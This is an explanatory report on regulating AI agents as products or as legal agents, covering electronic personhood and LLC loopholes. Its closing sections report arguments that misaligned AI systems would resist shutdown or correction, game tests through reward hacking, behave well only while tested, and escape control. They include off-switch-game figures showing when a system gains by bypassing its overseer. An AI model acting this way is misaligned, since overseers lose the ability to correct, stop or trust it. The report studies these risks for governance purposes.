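# Whether AI should be regulated as a product or as an agent, and the problem of controlling advanced systems

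## What "product", "agent" and "control" mean

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's own software, with limited human supervision. Companies now sell such systems to book travel, write and release computer code, and deal with customers. When an AI agent causes damage, lawyers can approach it in two established ways. They can treat it as a product, which the company that made it had a duty to make safe. Or they can ask on whose behalf it acted, as the law of agency does for employees, brokers and others who act for someone else. The choice affects who pays, what the victim has to prove, and what a government can demand before anyone gets hurt.

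### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a heating company buys an AI agent in January 2027, gives it control of customers' thermostats and tells it to cut energy costs by 10%. During a frost, the AI agent shuts off the heating in an occupied house. Burst pipes cost the customer 18,000 euros, and illness another 7,000. The company loses contracts worth 30,000 euros.

The instruction specified a saving but not how to achieve it. One party developed the AI agent, another deployed it, and the person in the cold house did neither. The losses are damaged property, damaged health and lost business, and compensation rules do not treat them all alike.

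### Products, services and defects

US courts often start from the definition of a product in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of judge-made law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The definition covers tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption (quoted in Bexis, 2023). Electricity and real estate can also count if they reach the user in a similar enough way. Services do not count, even when they are sold. If an engineer visits to adjust a boiler, the boiler is a product but the visit is a service, and a customer who complains about the visit generally has to show that the engineer was careless.

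Software does not fall clearly on either side of this line. Code is not tangible, and customers often pay for continuing access to a program without owning a copy. Courts have also refused to apply strict product liability where the complaint concerns information and not the object that carries it. One US appeals court, in an opinion that FindLaw reproduces, held that New Jersey's pretrial risk-assessment algorithm was not a product because nobody distributed it commercially, which the claimant had not contested on appeal, and because a formula is neither tangible property nor anything close to it.

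If something is a product, its maker or seller owes compensation only when it is defective. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) sorts defects into three kinds and gives a case for each.

- **Manufacture.** One unit departs from its own design. A child suffered severe burns while playing with a lighter that no longer had its safety latch. The court let the claim proceed, because a jury could conclude that this particular lighter was a bad one.
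- **Design.** The whole product line carries a risk that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. A worker injured his hand when a colleague accidentally started the machine he was loading. His employer later fitted a guard around it, and an appeals court found enough evidence for the design claim to go forward.
- **Warning.** The maker fails to tell users about a danger or how to avoid it. A family installed a smoke detector in a spot that smoke does not easily reach, and died in a fire two days later. The leaflet did mention the problem, somewhere in seven pages of small print. The court thought a jury could find that inadequate.

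Villasenor, writing for the Brookings Institution in 2019, applied these categories to an imaginary AI system that reads medical scans. If the system is unreliable on low-resolution images and the maker does not say so, that is a failure to warn. If learning from experience makes it better at spotting some abnormalities but much worse at others, a patient could allege a design defect. If the maker promised that the system would learn from radiologists' corrections but forgot to build the feature in, Villasenor sees a possible manufacturing defect. This last example fits the Restatement's wording because the product departs from its intended design, but every copy would have the fault, whereas the usual manufacturing defect is one faulty unit among thousands of good ones.

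The other distinction that matters here is between negligence and strict liability. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and the injured person has to prove it. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. The landmark American case is *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), in which a piece of wood flew out of a power tool and struck the user's forehead. The Supreme Court of California held the manufacturer liable without requiring proof of negligence, reasoning that companies that put defective products on the market should bear the cost of the injuries, rather than the injured people, who cannot protect themselves.

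Strict liability is less strict in practice than it sounds. According to the Congressional Research Service, many courts truly apply it only to manufacturing defects. For design defects, most US jurisdictions use some version of a "risk-utility" test, which compares the safety benefit of a different design with its cost. (An older test, based on whether the product was as safe as consumers expect, is now less widely used.) Courts weigh precautions against their cost in much the same way in negligence cases. This matters for AI because copies of a program are normally identical, so a complaint about how an AI agent behaved will usually concern its design or its warnings, where strict liability is weakest.

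### Three meanings of "agent"

In computer science, "agent" describes what a system does. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from the field. The broadest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that senses its environment and acts on it, including an ordinary thermostat. A narrower definition, from Yonadav Shavit and colleagues in 2023, requires that a system's actions consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance. This definition excludes the thermostat but includes the software that controls it in the example.

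Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat agency as a matter of degree along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, and generality. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without outside direction or control. A system at the bottom of their scale can act only as the person in charge dictates. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of 21 scholarly works, uses a slightly different idea, also from Russell and Norvig, that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of on what it perceives and learns. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) describes an agent's components as a language model with added resources for planning (breaking a large task into small ones), memory, and the use of outside software. These definitions and descriptions do not settle any legal question.

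In law, agency is a relationship between persons. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), it arises when one person, the principal, shows assent that another person, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Agent and Principal*, a definition for juries in US federal courts, adds that the principal controls, or has the right to control, the "manner and means" of the work.

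Agency requires both assent and control. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott describes a company that paid $8,000 to sponsor a website. When the site's operator published an allegedly defamatory message, the judges agreed that the sponsor was not liable for it, because the sponsorship agreement gave it no right to control the site's content. An agent can bind the principal to contracts and owes the principal loyalty and care, and the principal may have to pay for wrongs the agent commits.

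An agent's authority determines how far it can go, and a principal never spells out all of that authority. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by courier for $150 instead of by post for $75. The boss didn't mention price, but the assistant probably had implied authority to spend the money, because a reasonable person in that position would have believed that the boss wanted it. Apparent authority can also bind a principal when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has permission because of something the principal said or did.

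DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, is clear that software can be neither a principal nor an agent, because both must be persons. The common law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions unexpectedly, the user is in the same position as with any other broken tool. Unlike a program, she notes, an employee can go on a "frolic", a private errand during which the employee may injure someone without the employer having to pay. Kolt points out that the Restatement qualifies its position with the words "at present", and scholars disagree about how long that position should hold.

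A legal person is an entity that can hold rights and duties, own property, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons, and the Whanganui River in New Zealand has been one since 2017. The status evidently does not depend on having a mind; a legal system grants it for some purpose. A 2026 law-firm overview on Mondaq says US courts are unlikely to treat AI agents as legal persons, because the agents cannot pay damages or appear in court. That reasoning is a bit circular, since a company can pay damages only because the law allows it to own property, but the prediction is probably right.

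Someone who proposes to "treat AI as an agent" could mean that rules should become stricter as systems become more autonomous. They could also mean that the law should attribute a system's actions to the company that deployed it, much as if the company had sent an employee, or that the system should answer for itself. Desai and Riedl blame part of the confusion on the shared word. They cite a call to take "agent" seriously in its legal and social sense, and a 2011 book in which Samir Chopra and Laurence White conclude that the law will eventually have to make sufficiently independent systems legal persons. Kolt is unusually careful on this point. He uses "AI agent" as a technical term, draws on agency law for his analysis without claiming that it applies, and leaves personhood aside.

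The ambiguity matters because attribution and personhood can place liability on different parties. Attribution tends to make the heating company liable for the frozen house, whereas personhood could make the software liable even though it has no assets. That would protect the company through the sort of liability shield that Desai and Riedl warn against.

### Control, and systems that choose their own means

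In this report, control means people's ability to predict, direct, correct and stop an AI system. Human oversight is narrower and means that people monitor the system and can intervene in what it does. People can have oversight with very little control. An employee watching ten thousand thermostats on a screen is overseeing them in some sense, but if the software changes settings faster than anyone can read them, the employee will mostly learn about mistakes afterwards.

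In agency law, by contrast, control is the principal's right to assess the agent's performance, give instructions and end the relationship. The heating company has all of these rights over its software but may still not know what is happening in a particular house.

The gap grows when people set the goal and the system works out the steps. Desai and Riedl use chess to show why. A program that can only see the board and move the pieces will try to win within the rules. A program with a wider range of actions might distract its opponent, or make an illegal move while the opponent looks away, and still be pursuing exactly the objective it was given. They also cite an example from Shavit and colleagues, in which an AI agent told to order the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake buys a plane ticket to Japan. Cutting the heat in an occupied house is a similar case, because it does save energy.

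Product law has trouble with AI agents because the test for a design defect depends on which risks were foreseeable. Older software agents had a bounded set of responses, at least in principle, so an engineer could trace an error to its source. Desai and Riedl argue that AI agents built on language models have no such limit, so no developer can review every possible action. Villasenor argues that if a system has rewritten its own algorithm, it is hard to say who made the mistake. I do not think these difficulties defeat a design claim.

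A developer can fail to foresee a particular act and still foresee the type of harm, so how specific the foresight has to be matters a good deal.

Under agency law, an agent's implied authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed the principal wanted, and courts have no settled way of ascribing a belief to software. Kolt also doubts that the usual sanctions, such as financial penalties or social disapproval, could be applied to an AI agent. A principal is generally not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, so the more strangely an AI agent behaves, the stronger the company's defence against the victim's claim. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks that agency stops being useful at this point. DeMott's rule that software is a tool removes this defence, but it groups AI agents with fax machines, which never choose their own next step.

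### Rules before harm and rules after it

Some rules apply before anything goes wrong. An authority may have to approve a system or company, an outside auditor may examine it against a stated standard, or a public body may supervise the developer as it works. The EU's AI Act, which ties safeguards to the level of risk, consists mainly of such rules. Other rules apply afterwards, through compensation for victims and penalties for offenders.

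Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, says the United States has few rules of the earlier kind for the large general-purpose models beneath today's AI agents. That leaves tort law, the general law of compensation for wrongs, which applies to new technologies without new legislation. He prefers negligence to the stricter alternatives because it is flexible enough for systems with such a wide range of abilities. But he thinks liability is not enough, because a developer that investigates a new danger may be producing evidence for a future lawsuit. This gives it a reason not to investigate, or not to disclose what it finds. Since everyone else depends on developers to discover these dangers, he calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check the developers' work.

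Rules that apply before harm occurs work only if somebody knows what to check. These rules and liability after harm also affect each other, since a standard written for inspectors can end up determining who pays damages. Lawfare notes that courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and that ignoring industry safety standards counts heavily against a defendant.

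Whenever it operates, a rule also has to attach to something:

- the artefact, meaning the model or the software itself, for instance a test that it must pass before sale;
- its use, for instance a ban on letting any AI agent control the heating of occupied homes without a human check;
- the company, for instance a duty on developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents;
- the system's conduct, for instance a rule that heating must stay on during a frost, whatever software runs it and whatever its instructions were.

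Product liability depends mostly on the condition of the product when it left the maker. Agency law starts with the agent's conduct and assigns the legal consequences to the principal. In the heating example, a test before sale would bind the developer, while a restriction on use would bind the heating company from the day it connected the thermostats.

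## The proposal to make machines legal persons, and its rejection, from 2006

Neither of those rules would make the software itself pay for the cold house. The 2006 Restatement of Agency excluded that possibility by treating programs as their users' instruments, and a textbook by Kleinberger (2011) taught the same rule.

Samir Chopra and Laurence White challenged this in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). Their reasons were largely practical, and many concerned contracts. Suppose a company lets a program spend up to 10,000 euros on fuel, and the program orders 100,000 euros' worth. If the program is only a tool, the company has placed the order, just as if an employee had typed the wrong figure. If the program is a legal agent, it has exceeded its actual authority, and the seller can enforce the contract only on the basis of apparent authority. Agency law would protect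 the company from a freak order and the seller from a company that tries to disown an ordinary one.

Chopra and White thought a program could play this role without having rights of its own. Roman slaves made binding contracts for their masters although Roman law treated them as property. Full legal personhood was a separate, later step. European politicians, who were concerned with injuries rather than contracts, went straight to that step.

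### "Electronic persons"

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to study several ways of compensating people harmed by robots. The last was to create, "in the long run", a special legal status under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. A committee draft of May 2016 had also mentioned "specific rights", but the adopted text did not.

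Members wanted a common EU definition of a smart robot, and one of its elements was "at least a minor physical support". Most AI agents that companies sell today are software running in a data centre, so they would probably not have met the definition.

The resolution passed comfortably, though accounts of the vote differ. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, an official summary, gives 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, while *Do robots have rights?*, an article from the law firm CMS, gives 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions. Zevenbergen (2018) notes that the resolution was non-legislative. It asked the Commission to explore an idea and did not change anyone's rights.

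The proposal addressed a possible gap in responsibility. Existing rules work when a victim can trace the harm to a person who could have foreseen and avoided it. A robot that learns from its own experience may do something that nobody foresaw, so perhaps nobody was careless. The victim could still sue the manufacturer under the EU's product liability directive of 1985, but would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If that also failed, the victim would get nothing. Making the robot an electronic person would at least give the victim someone to sue.

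Parliament overstated this gap. Members wrote that the directive could cover only a robot's manufacturing defects, but it defined a defective product as one that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, so a badly designed robot could also be defective. Members also acknowledged that the law could hold manufacturers, owners or users strictly liable, and strict liability could close much of the gap without creating a new kind of legal person.

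The other options on Parliament's list could achieve much of what electronic personality was meant to. The law could require owners or producers to buy insurance, as it does car owners, and a fund could pay where no insurance applied. A public register could give each robot a number, so that a victim could find out who was responsible for it. Members also suggested limited liability for manufacturers, owners and users who paid into a fund. Critics of electronic personality feared that it would give companies exactly this kind of protection, but limited liability was a separate option that did not require personality.

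### The corporation as a precedent

Supporters said the proposal was not exotic. *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (Delcker, 2018) traces the idea of an artificial person to the 13th century, when Pope Innocent IV gave monasteries that status, which companies now have almost everywhere. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told Delcker that robots should have some sort of legal personality "like companies have". A robot would not be able to marry, but it would have compulsory insurance, perhaps financed from wealth it had accumulated.

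The history of companies also shows the risk of creating legal persons that can properly be sued but have very little money. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi sued a man who had split his taxi business among ten companies. Each company owned two cabs and carried only the minimum insurance of 10,000 dollars per cab. New York's highest court held that the complaint, as drafted, did not justify making the owner pay personally.

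The same thing could happen to the heating customer, who lost 25,000 euros. If the AI agent were an electronic person with 10,000 euros of insurance, and the customer could sue nobody else, 15,000 euros would remain unpaid. If the customer could also sue the heating company and the developer, making the agent an electronic person would do no harm but would add little, because the law could directly require whoever funds the electronic person to pay.

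Most of the dispute depends on whether an electronic person would be liable alongside the people behind it or in their place, which Parliament did not specify.

### The objections, and Parliament's reversal

In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accept that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person, but they think it would be a mistake. Legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties, and lawmakers can grant some of them without the rest. But the new person might own nothing, so a judgment against it would be worthless. People could route risky business through it and keep the profits. Punishment would also have no obvious effect on a machine that does not mind losing money or being shut down. The same is true of a company, but its shareholders can lose their investment and its directors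 can go to prison.

The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, argued in May 2017 that liability both compensates victims and gives manufacturers a reason to be careful. Manufacturers may lose that reason if the liability moves to the robot.

In April 2018, Delcker reported, 156 experts from 14 European countries told the Commission in an open letter that personhood for robots would be inappropriate from a "legal and ethical perspective". In the letter, quoted by Euronews (2018), they called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". Nathalie Nevejans, the French law professor behind the letter, said that personhood would erase the manufacturers' responsibility. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who signed it, called Parliament's position "a slimy way" for manufacturers to get out of their responsibility.

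The letter also argued that no existing kind of personhood fitted robots. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a signatory's account that counts 257 names by June, explains that robots with the same personhood as humans might acquire human rights, which the letter said would be incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The letter rejected the company model because a company has human beings who represent and direct it. The first argument seems weak, since supporters were asking for something like company status and had disclaimed human rights. The second is better, because a robot with human directors would be much like an ordinary company that owns a robot, and a robot without them would lack the feature that makes companies governable.

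Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg politician who had led the work in Parliament, was not especially attached to the idea. She told Delcker that existing law was inadequate and that she had wanted a public debate. She said that "maybe at the end of the day" the conclusion would be that legal personality was a bad idea.

In October 2020, the European Parliament adopted *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution states that harm done by AI systems is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them, and that it is therefore "not necessary" to give the systems legal personality. In an annexed draft regulation, Parliament said any change in the law should start by clarifying that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

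Its alternative was to make operators liable. A "frontend" operator, such as the heating company in the running example, exercises some control over the risk of running the system and benefits from its operation. A "backend" operator, which could be the developer, continuously defines the system's features and provides data and support. The backend rule would apply only where product liability law did not already cover the developer. A victim could claim the whole sum from either operator, and the operators would then divide it according to how much control each had. Operators of listed high-risk systems would be strictly liable. For other systems, the law would presume that the operator was at fault unless the operator proved otherwise. Members foresaw that an operator might plead that the system had acted on its own, but they thought whoever creates or controls a risk should still be responsible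 for it.

This answers the compensation argument fairly directly. Parliament rejected personality as a solution to the liability problem of the time, in another non-binding text. The argument does not show that personality could never be useful, and Parliament did not claim that it did. On the same day, by 612 votes to 66 with 12 abstentions, Parliament also adopted *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020), which opposed personality partly because it might reduce the incentives of human creators.

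*Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, an essay published in reply, argues that legal personality would help victims, contrary to Parliament's view. AI systems reach people through chains of developers, deployers and licensees in several countries, and an injured person may need expensive lawyers to work out which of them to sue. A "digital person" would be a single, local and visible defendant. The essay also argues that lack of a conscience is no reason to refuse AI systems personality, since companies have none either. Both points are fair, but a public register or a rule that the operator pays first would also give the victim a visible defendant, and an operator is more likely to have money. The essay concedes that some companies might use personality to escape liability, perhaps with self-driving cars, and suggests excluding such cases.

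Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, uses agency law to reach almost the same conclusion as Parliament. She compares an AI system to an employee who cannot pay damages. The victim of such an employee sues the employer, and Lior would likewise have the human principal pay for the AI system's accidents, without giving the system any rights or duties.

### A way in through company law

While Europe debated whether to create a new kind of legal person, some American lawyers argued that existing law already allowed something very similar. Their argument relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, a form of business whose owners, called members, are not normally liable for its debts. The members can write almost any management arrangement into an operating agreement.

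Shawn Bayern, a law professor, described the method in a series of articles from 2014. Somebody forms an LLC with one member and an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides. The member then withdraws, leaving a legal person with software making its decisions and no human owner.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who examined the idea in 2018, concluded that this version does not work because, under the uniform act on which many states base their LLC laws, a company that has no members for 90 consecutive days must dissolve. In Bayern's second version, a founder sets up two LLCs controlled by the same software, makes each the sole member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company then has a member, but neither has a human one. Scherer accepted that there was some kind of loophole through which an AI system could effectively control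 an LLC and have the functional equivalent of personhood. It is uncertain whether a court would respect such an arrangement if a creditor or a victim objected.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki was alarmed by the possibility. He expected companies without human controllers to do best in crime, because there would be nobody to imprison. He also doubted that any one government could stop them. Registries generally do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company banned in one place can move its registration to another. A legislature could require every company to have an identifiable human controller, but he thought it would have trouble enforcing the requirement alone.

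Under this approach, the LLC remains the legal person and the software never becomes one. This distinction matters for the state laws that followed.

### State bans

In 2022, Idaho passed a statute under which artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". Utah followed in 2024 with a law under which a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" a list of things that includes AI, bodies of water, land, plants and astronomical objects. Judging by these lists, AI was not the only concern. Campaigners elsewhere had won legal personhood for rivers, and these laws prevent that too.

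Neither ban prevents a court from holding a company responsible for what its software does. The bans also don't clearly cover an LLC controlled by software, because a state that recognises the LLC has not, at least formally, recognised the AI system as a person. Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, call the two laws reactive and favour a more graduated approach that reserves "qualified legal personhood" for future systems that set long-term goals and are deeply embedded in social life.

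Ning and Ding propose a lesser status for companion robots, AI tutors and autonomous customer-service agents that includes protection against "arbitrary deactivation". They base this on the relationships people form with such systems, and make no claim about what the systems experience. An elderly person may well suffer when a company switches off a companion robot, but the law could give that person a right against the company without giving the machine legal protection against being stopped.

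### Rights as a safety measure

Most of the arguments so far are about who pays after an accident. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein ask how to avoid a conflict between people and future AI systems that can plan ahead and have their own goals. If a system's goals differ from people's, they have a reason to switch it off or retrain it. A system that expects this has a reason to resist or strike first, and people who expect resistance have a reason to act sooner.

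Salib and Goldstein analyse this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking although both would prefer peace. Suppose, for illustration, that each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do, while a lone attacker gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Attacking is then the better choice whatever the other side does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

They propose solving this by giving such systems a few private-law rights, namely to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs, so that the two sides could trade. If trade is worth 2 to each side and ends when either attacks, a side with a peaceful partner gets 5 by staying peaceful and only 4 by attacking. A bare promise not to switch the system off would be less convincing, because people would gain little from keeping it. Property would also give the system something to lose, which partly answers the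 claim that punishment cannot work on a machine.

Trade does not remove the danger, even in this simple version. If one side attacks, the other still gets 0 by holding back and 1 by attacking, so peace depends on each side expecting the other to stay peaceful. It also depends on the gains from trade lasting. A system that could do nearly everything without human help, or could take what it wanted by force, would have much less reason to keep trading. Meanwhile, it could use its property to hire people and rent computers, which would make it harder to stop. Because software can be copied, a court would also have to decide which of a thousand identical copies owned the money.

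Desai and Riedl object to treating software like a human representative. They think this arguably helps people who want to claim that the software has reached human-level intelligence or even consciousness. They read a later article by Goldstein and Salib, *AI Rights for Economic Flourishing* (2025), as a call to treat such software as humans. Treating software as humans would go further than the 2024 proposal, whose three rights any company already has. The 2024 proposal also concerns systems with stable goals and the ability to bargain over them, so it gives little reason to make today's customer-service software a legal person.

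The Law Commission of England and Wales, the public body that recommends law reforms there, discussed the question in a July 2025 discussion paper on AI and the law. It described legal personality for AI systems as a potentially radical option. Personality might fill gaps where no human or company is liable, but it might also shield developers from responsibility. The Commission thought that current systems may not be advanced enough to justify the change, but that AI was developing quickly enough for the option to be worth discussing now. It made no proposal for or against legal personality, and left open which systems might qualify and what rights and duties they would have.

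## Why advanced AI is hard to predict, test and oversee: theory and evidence, 2014 to 2026

Salib and Goldstein's proposal depends on a claim that computer scientists had debated for years, that a capable AI system may have reason to resist being switched off. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way to keep thinking machines subservient. Both legal framings assume that people can control AI systems in some similar way. Product law relies on a maker who can test a system before selling it, and agency law relies on a principal who can give instructions and end the relationship.

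### Goals that people state wrongly

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the problem its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that intelligence does not bring good goals with it, so a very capable system could pursue almost anything, including the manufacture of as many paperclips as possible. Whatever the final goal, the system would get further with more resources. It would also get further if it stayed switched on and nobody rewrote its goal, because a system with a new goal stops working towards the old one. So a system with the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, and while it is still weak it has a reason to behave well. ("Goal" here means the outcome that the system's choices tend to bring about. The argument doesn't need the system to feel anything.)

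Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), blamed the way engineers specify objectives. They give a machine a fixed objective and improve its ability to achieve it, and anything they forgot to include has no weight in what the machine does. In one of his thought experiments, a robot removes the acid from the oceans and suffocates humanity by doing so. In the heating example, the objective was a 10% saving, so a technician who turns the heat back on interferes with it. The thermostat software doesn't plan for such interference, but Russell worried about systems that could.

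David Leslie, reviewing the book in *Nature*, struggled to see any intelligence in the ocean robot, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thought that general intelligence could not exist without common sense and social judgment. Their doubts are reasonable for today's language models, which usually understand what an instruction leaves unsaid. But a system can understand well what people want even if its training hasn't made it act on that understanding. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, that models had become better at "reward hacking", or scoring well on a test through a loophole instead of doing the task.

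### The off-switch game

Russell proposed making machines uncertain about what people want, so that they have to learn it from what people do, including when people reach for the off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, had put this idea into a small mathematical model a few years earlier. In the model, a system aims to produce value for a person but does not know how valuable the action it is considering would be. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it.

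Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person always knows which case applies, they allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The system does better by leaving the off switch alone, even though nobody programmed it to obey, because the person's decision reflects information the system lacks.

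Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever case applies. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

With an error rate of 0.1, waiting is worth 5. At 0.4 it is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and beyond that the system does better by bypassing the person. The result also depends on how confident the system was to begin with:

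| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect overseer | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, waiting for the person's decision improves the expected outcome only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the system. If the system is 99% sure, deferring to an overseer who errs one time in fifty makes the expected outcome worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

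If the stakes are unequal, with the bad outcome worth −100 instead of −10, acting at once is worth −34, and the system would do better to switch itself off. Waiting is worth 6 − 46*e*, so it remains the best choice only if the person errs less than about 13% of the time.

The model assumes that the system's purpose really is the person's benefit, that there is a single decision, and that the person is roughly rational. The version with human error assumes that mistakes happen mostly when little is at stake. In the model, the person's decision is also the only source of information about what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that if there were other sources, the system might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. A designer can make a system easier to correct by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this makes it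 less useful commercially, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original's particular assumptions about beliefs and errors as typically unrealistic and replaces them with a general treatment.

Ryan Carey made a more serious criticism in 2018, showing that the result can fail if programmers make a mistake about what the system is uncertain about. Suppose every hypothesis the thermostat software considers is about money, and none is about people needing warmth. The software then learns nothing useful from a technician reaching for the switch, and may rationally ignore them. Another objection is that a system becomes less uncertain as it observes people, which moves it down the table and weakens its reason to wait. The overseer may also see less than the system does, a situation that *The Partially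 Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models.

Nobody builds today's commercial AI agents to explicitly maximise a person's unknown preferences, so the game does not predict how they will behave. It is mainly useful for showing when it makes sense for an AI to defer to its overseer, which depends largely on how often the overseer is wrong.

### How well people oversee machines

An overseer who approves every action, good or bad, adds no value. In the first example above, waiting for such a person is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, the same as the system would have achieved alone. Real overseers drift in this direction. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny automation bias, and Bengio and colleagues say early evidence suggests that relying on AI tools encourages it.

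In a classic experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed roughly three in five of the events it failed to point out, while students without it noticed nearly all of them. Some also followed the aid's wrong recommendations even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. The students were not trained operators, but the comparison with the unaided group suggests that the aid made them look less carefully.

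A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had the same structure. An Uber test car under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. US investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer drove, and was relying on a human safety operator, who had been looking at her phone. The operator's presence did little to prevent the accident, but it largely determined who was blamed. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

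AI agents are harder to oversee because they take so many actions. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and a human checker catches 60% of those. Four harmful actions get through every day, even if the checker's attention never slips. Kolt doubts that monitoring designed for human agents will work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at a speed and scale no person can match. A company can slow the agent down so someone can check each step, but it then loses much of the agent's benefit.

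*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act's approach to human oversight, which Article 14 requires for high-risk systems, suits AI agents badly because companies intend them to run largely without people. Oversight can still work when decisions are few, slow and reversible, and the overseer can check the facts independently. For example, a heating engineer who reviews three proposed shutdowns a day, with a thermometer reading from each house, is reasonably well placed to stop a bad one.

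### Tests that are dangerous or uninformative

If people cannot reliably catch bad actions as they happen, they can try to find out beforehand how a system will behave. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued in *Science* in April 2024 that this would not work either for what they called long-term planning agents. They defined such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to do more for a given goal over a long time horizon. The host read out this definition when Cohen gave a podcast interview to the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, in September 2024.

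Their concern is whether such a system would escape human control if it could. A tester could find out by giving it a real opportunity, but if the system took it, the test would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. The tester could instead offer a fake opportunity inside a sealed environment. But a system capable enough to recognise the fake has a reason to behave well until deployment, and a well-intentioned system would behave the same way, so passing is very little evidence of safety. Cohen expects the method to work on weaker systems and then stop working, possibly after years of papers reporting success. *Position* (2025), which argues that regulators should focus on sequences of autonomous actions, restates the dilemma and compares it to a job interview, where people are also on their best behaviour.

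The dilemma matters only if some of these systems would take the opportunity. Cohen thinks they would because of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a system for good results so that it learns to produce more of them. A sufficiently advanced system of this kind would be very good at obtaining reward. Securing the most reward possible means removing anything that might interrupt it, and people can interrupt it. The argument assumes that the system forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, acts rationally when uncertain, does not rule out that tampering with the source of its reward would bring more reward, and can experiment without losing much. It also assumes that a takeover is physically possible. Cohen accepts that some long-term planners would be harmless or even "magnificent", but says nobody knows how to identify or build those.

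They therefore propose a ban on developers building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and strict controls on the resources needed to build them, according to *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow. In the interview, Cohen proposed identifying such systems by a list of dangerous capabilities and an estimate of the computation and training they require. He conceded that the ban would catch some harmless systems, and said governments should relax it as the science improved.

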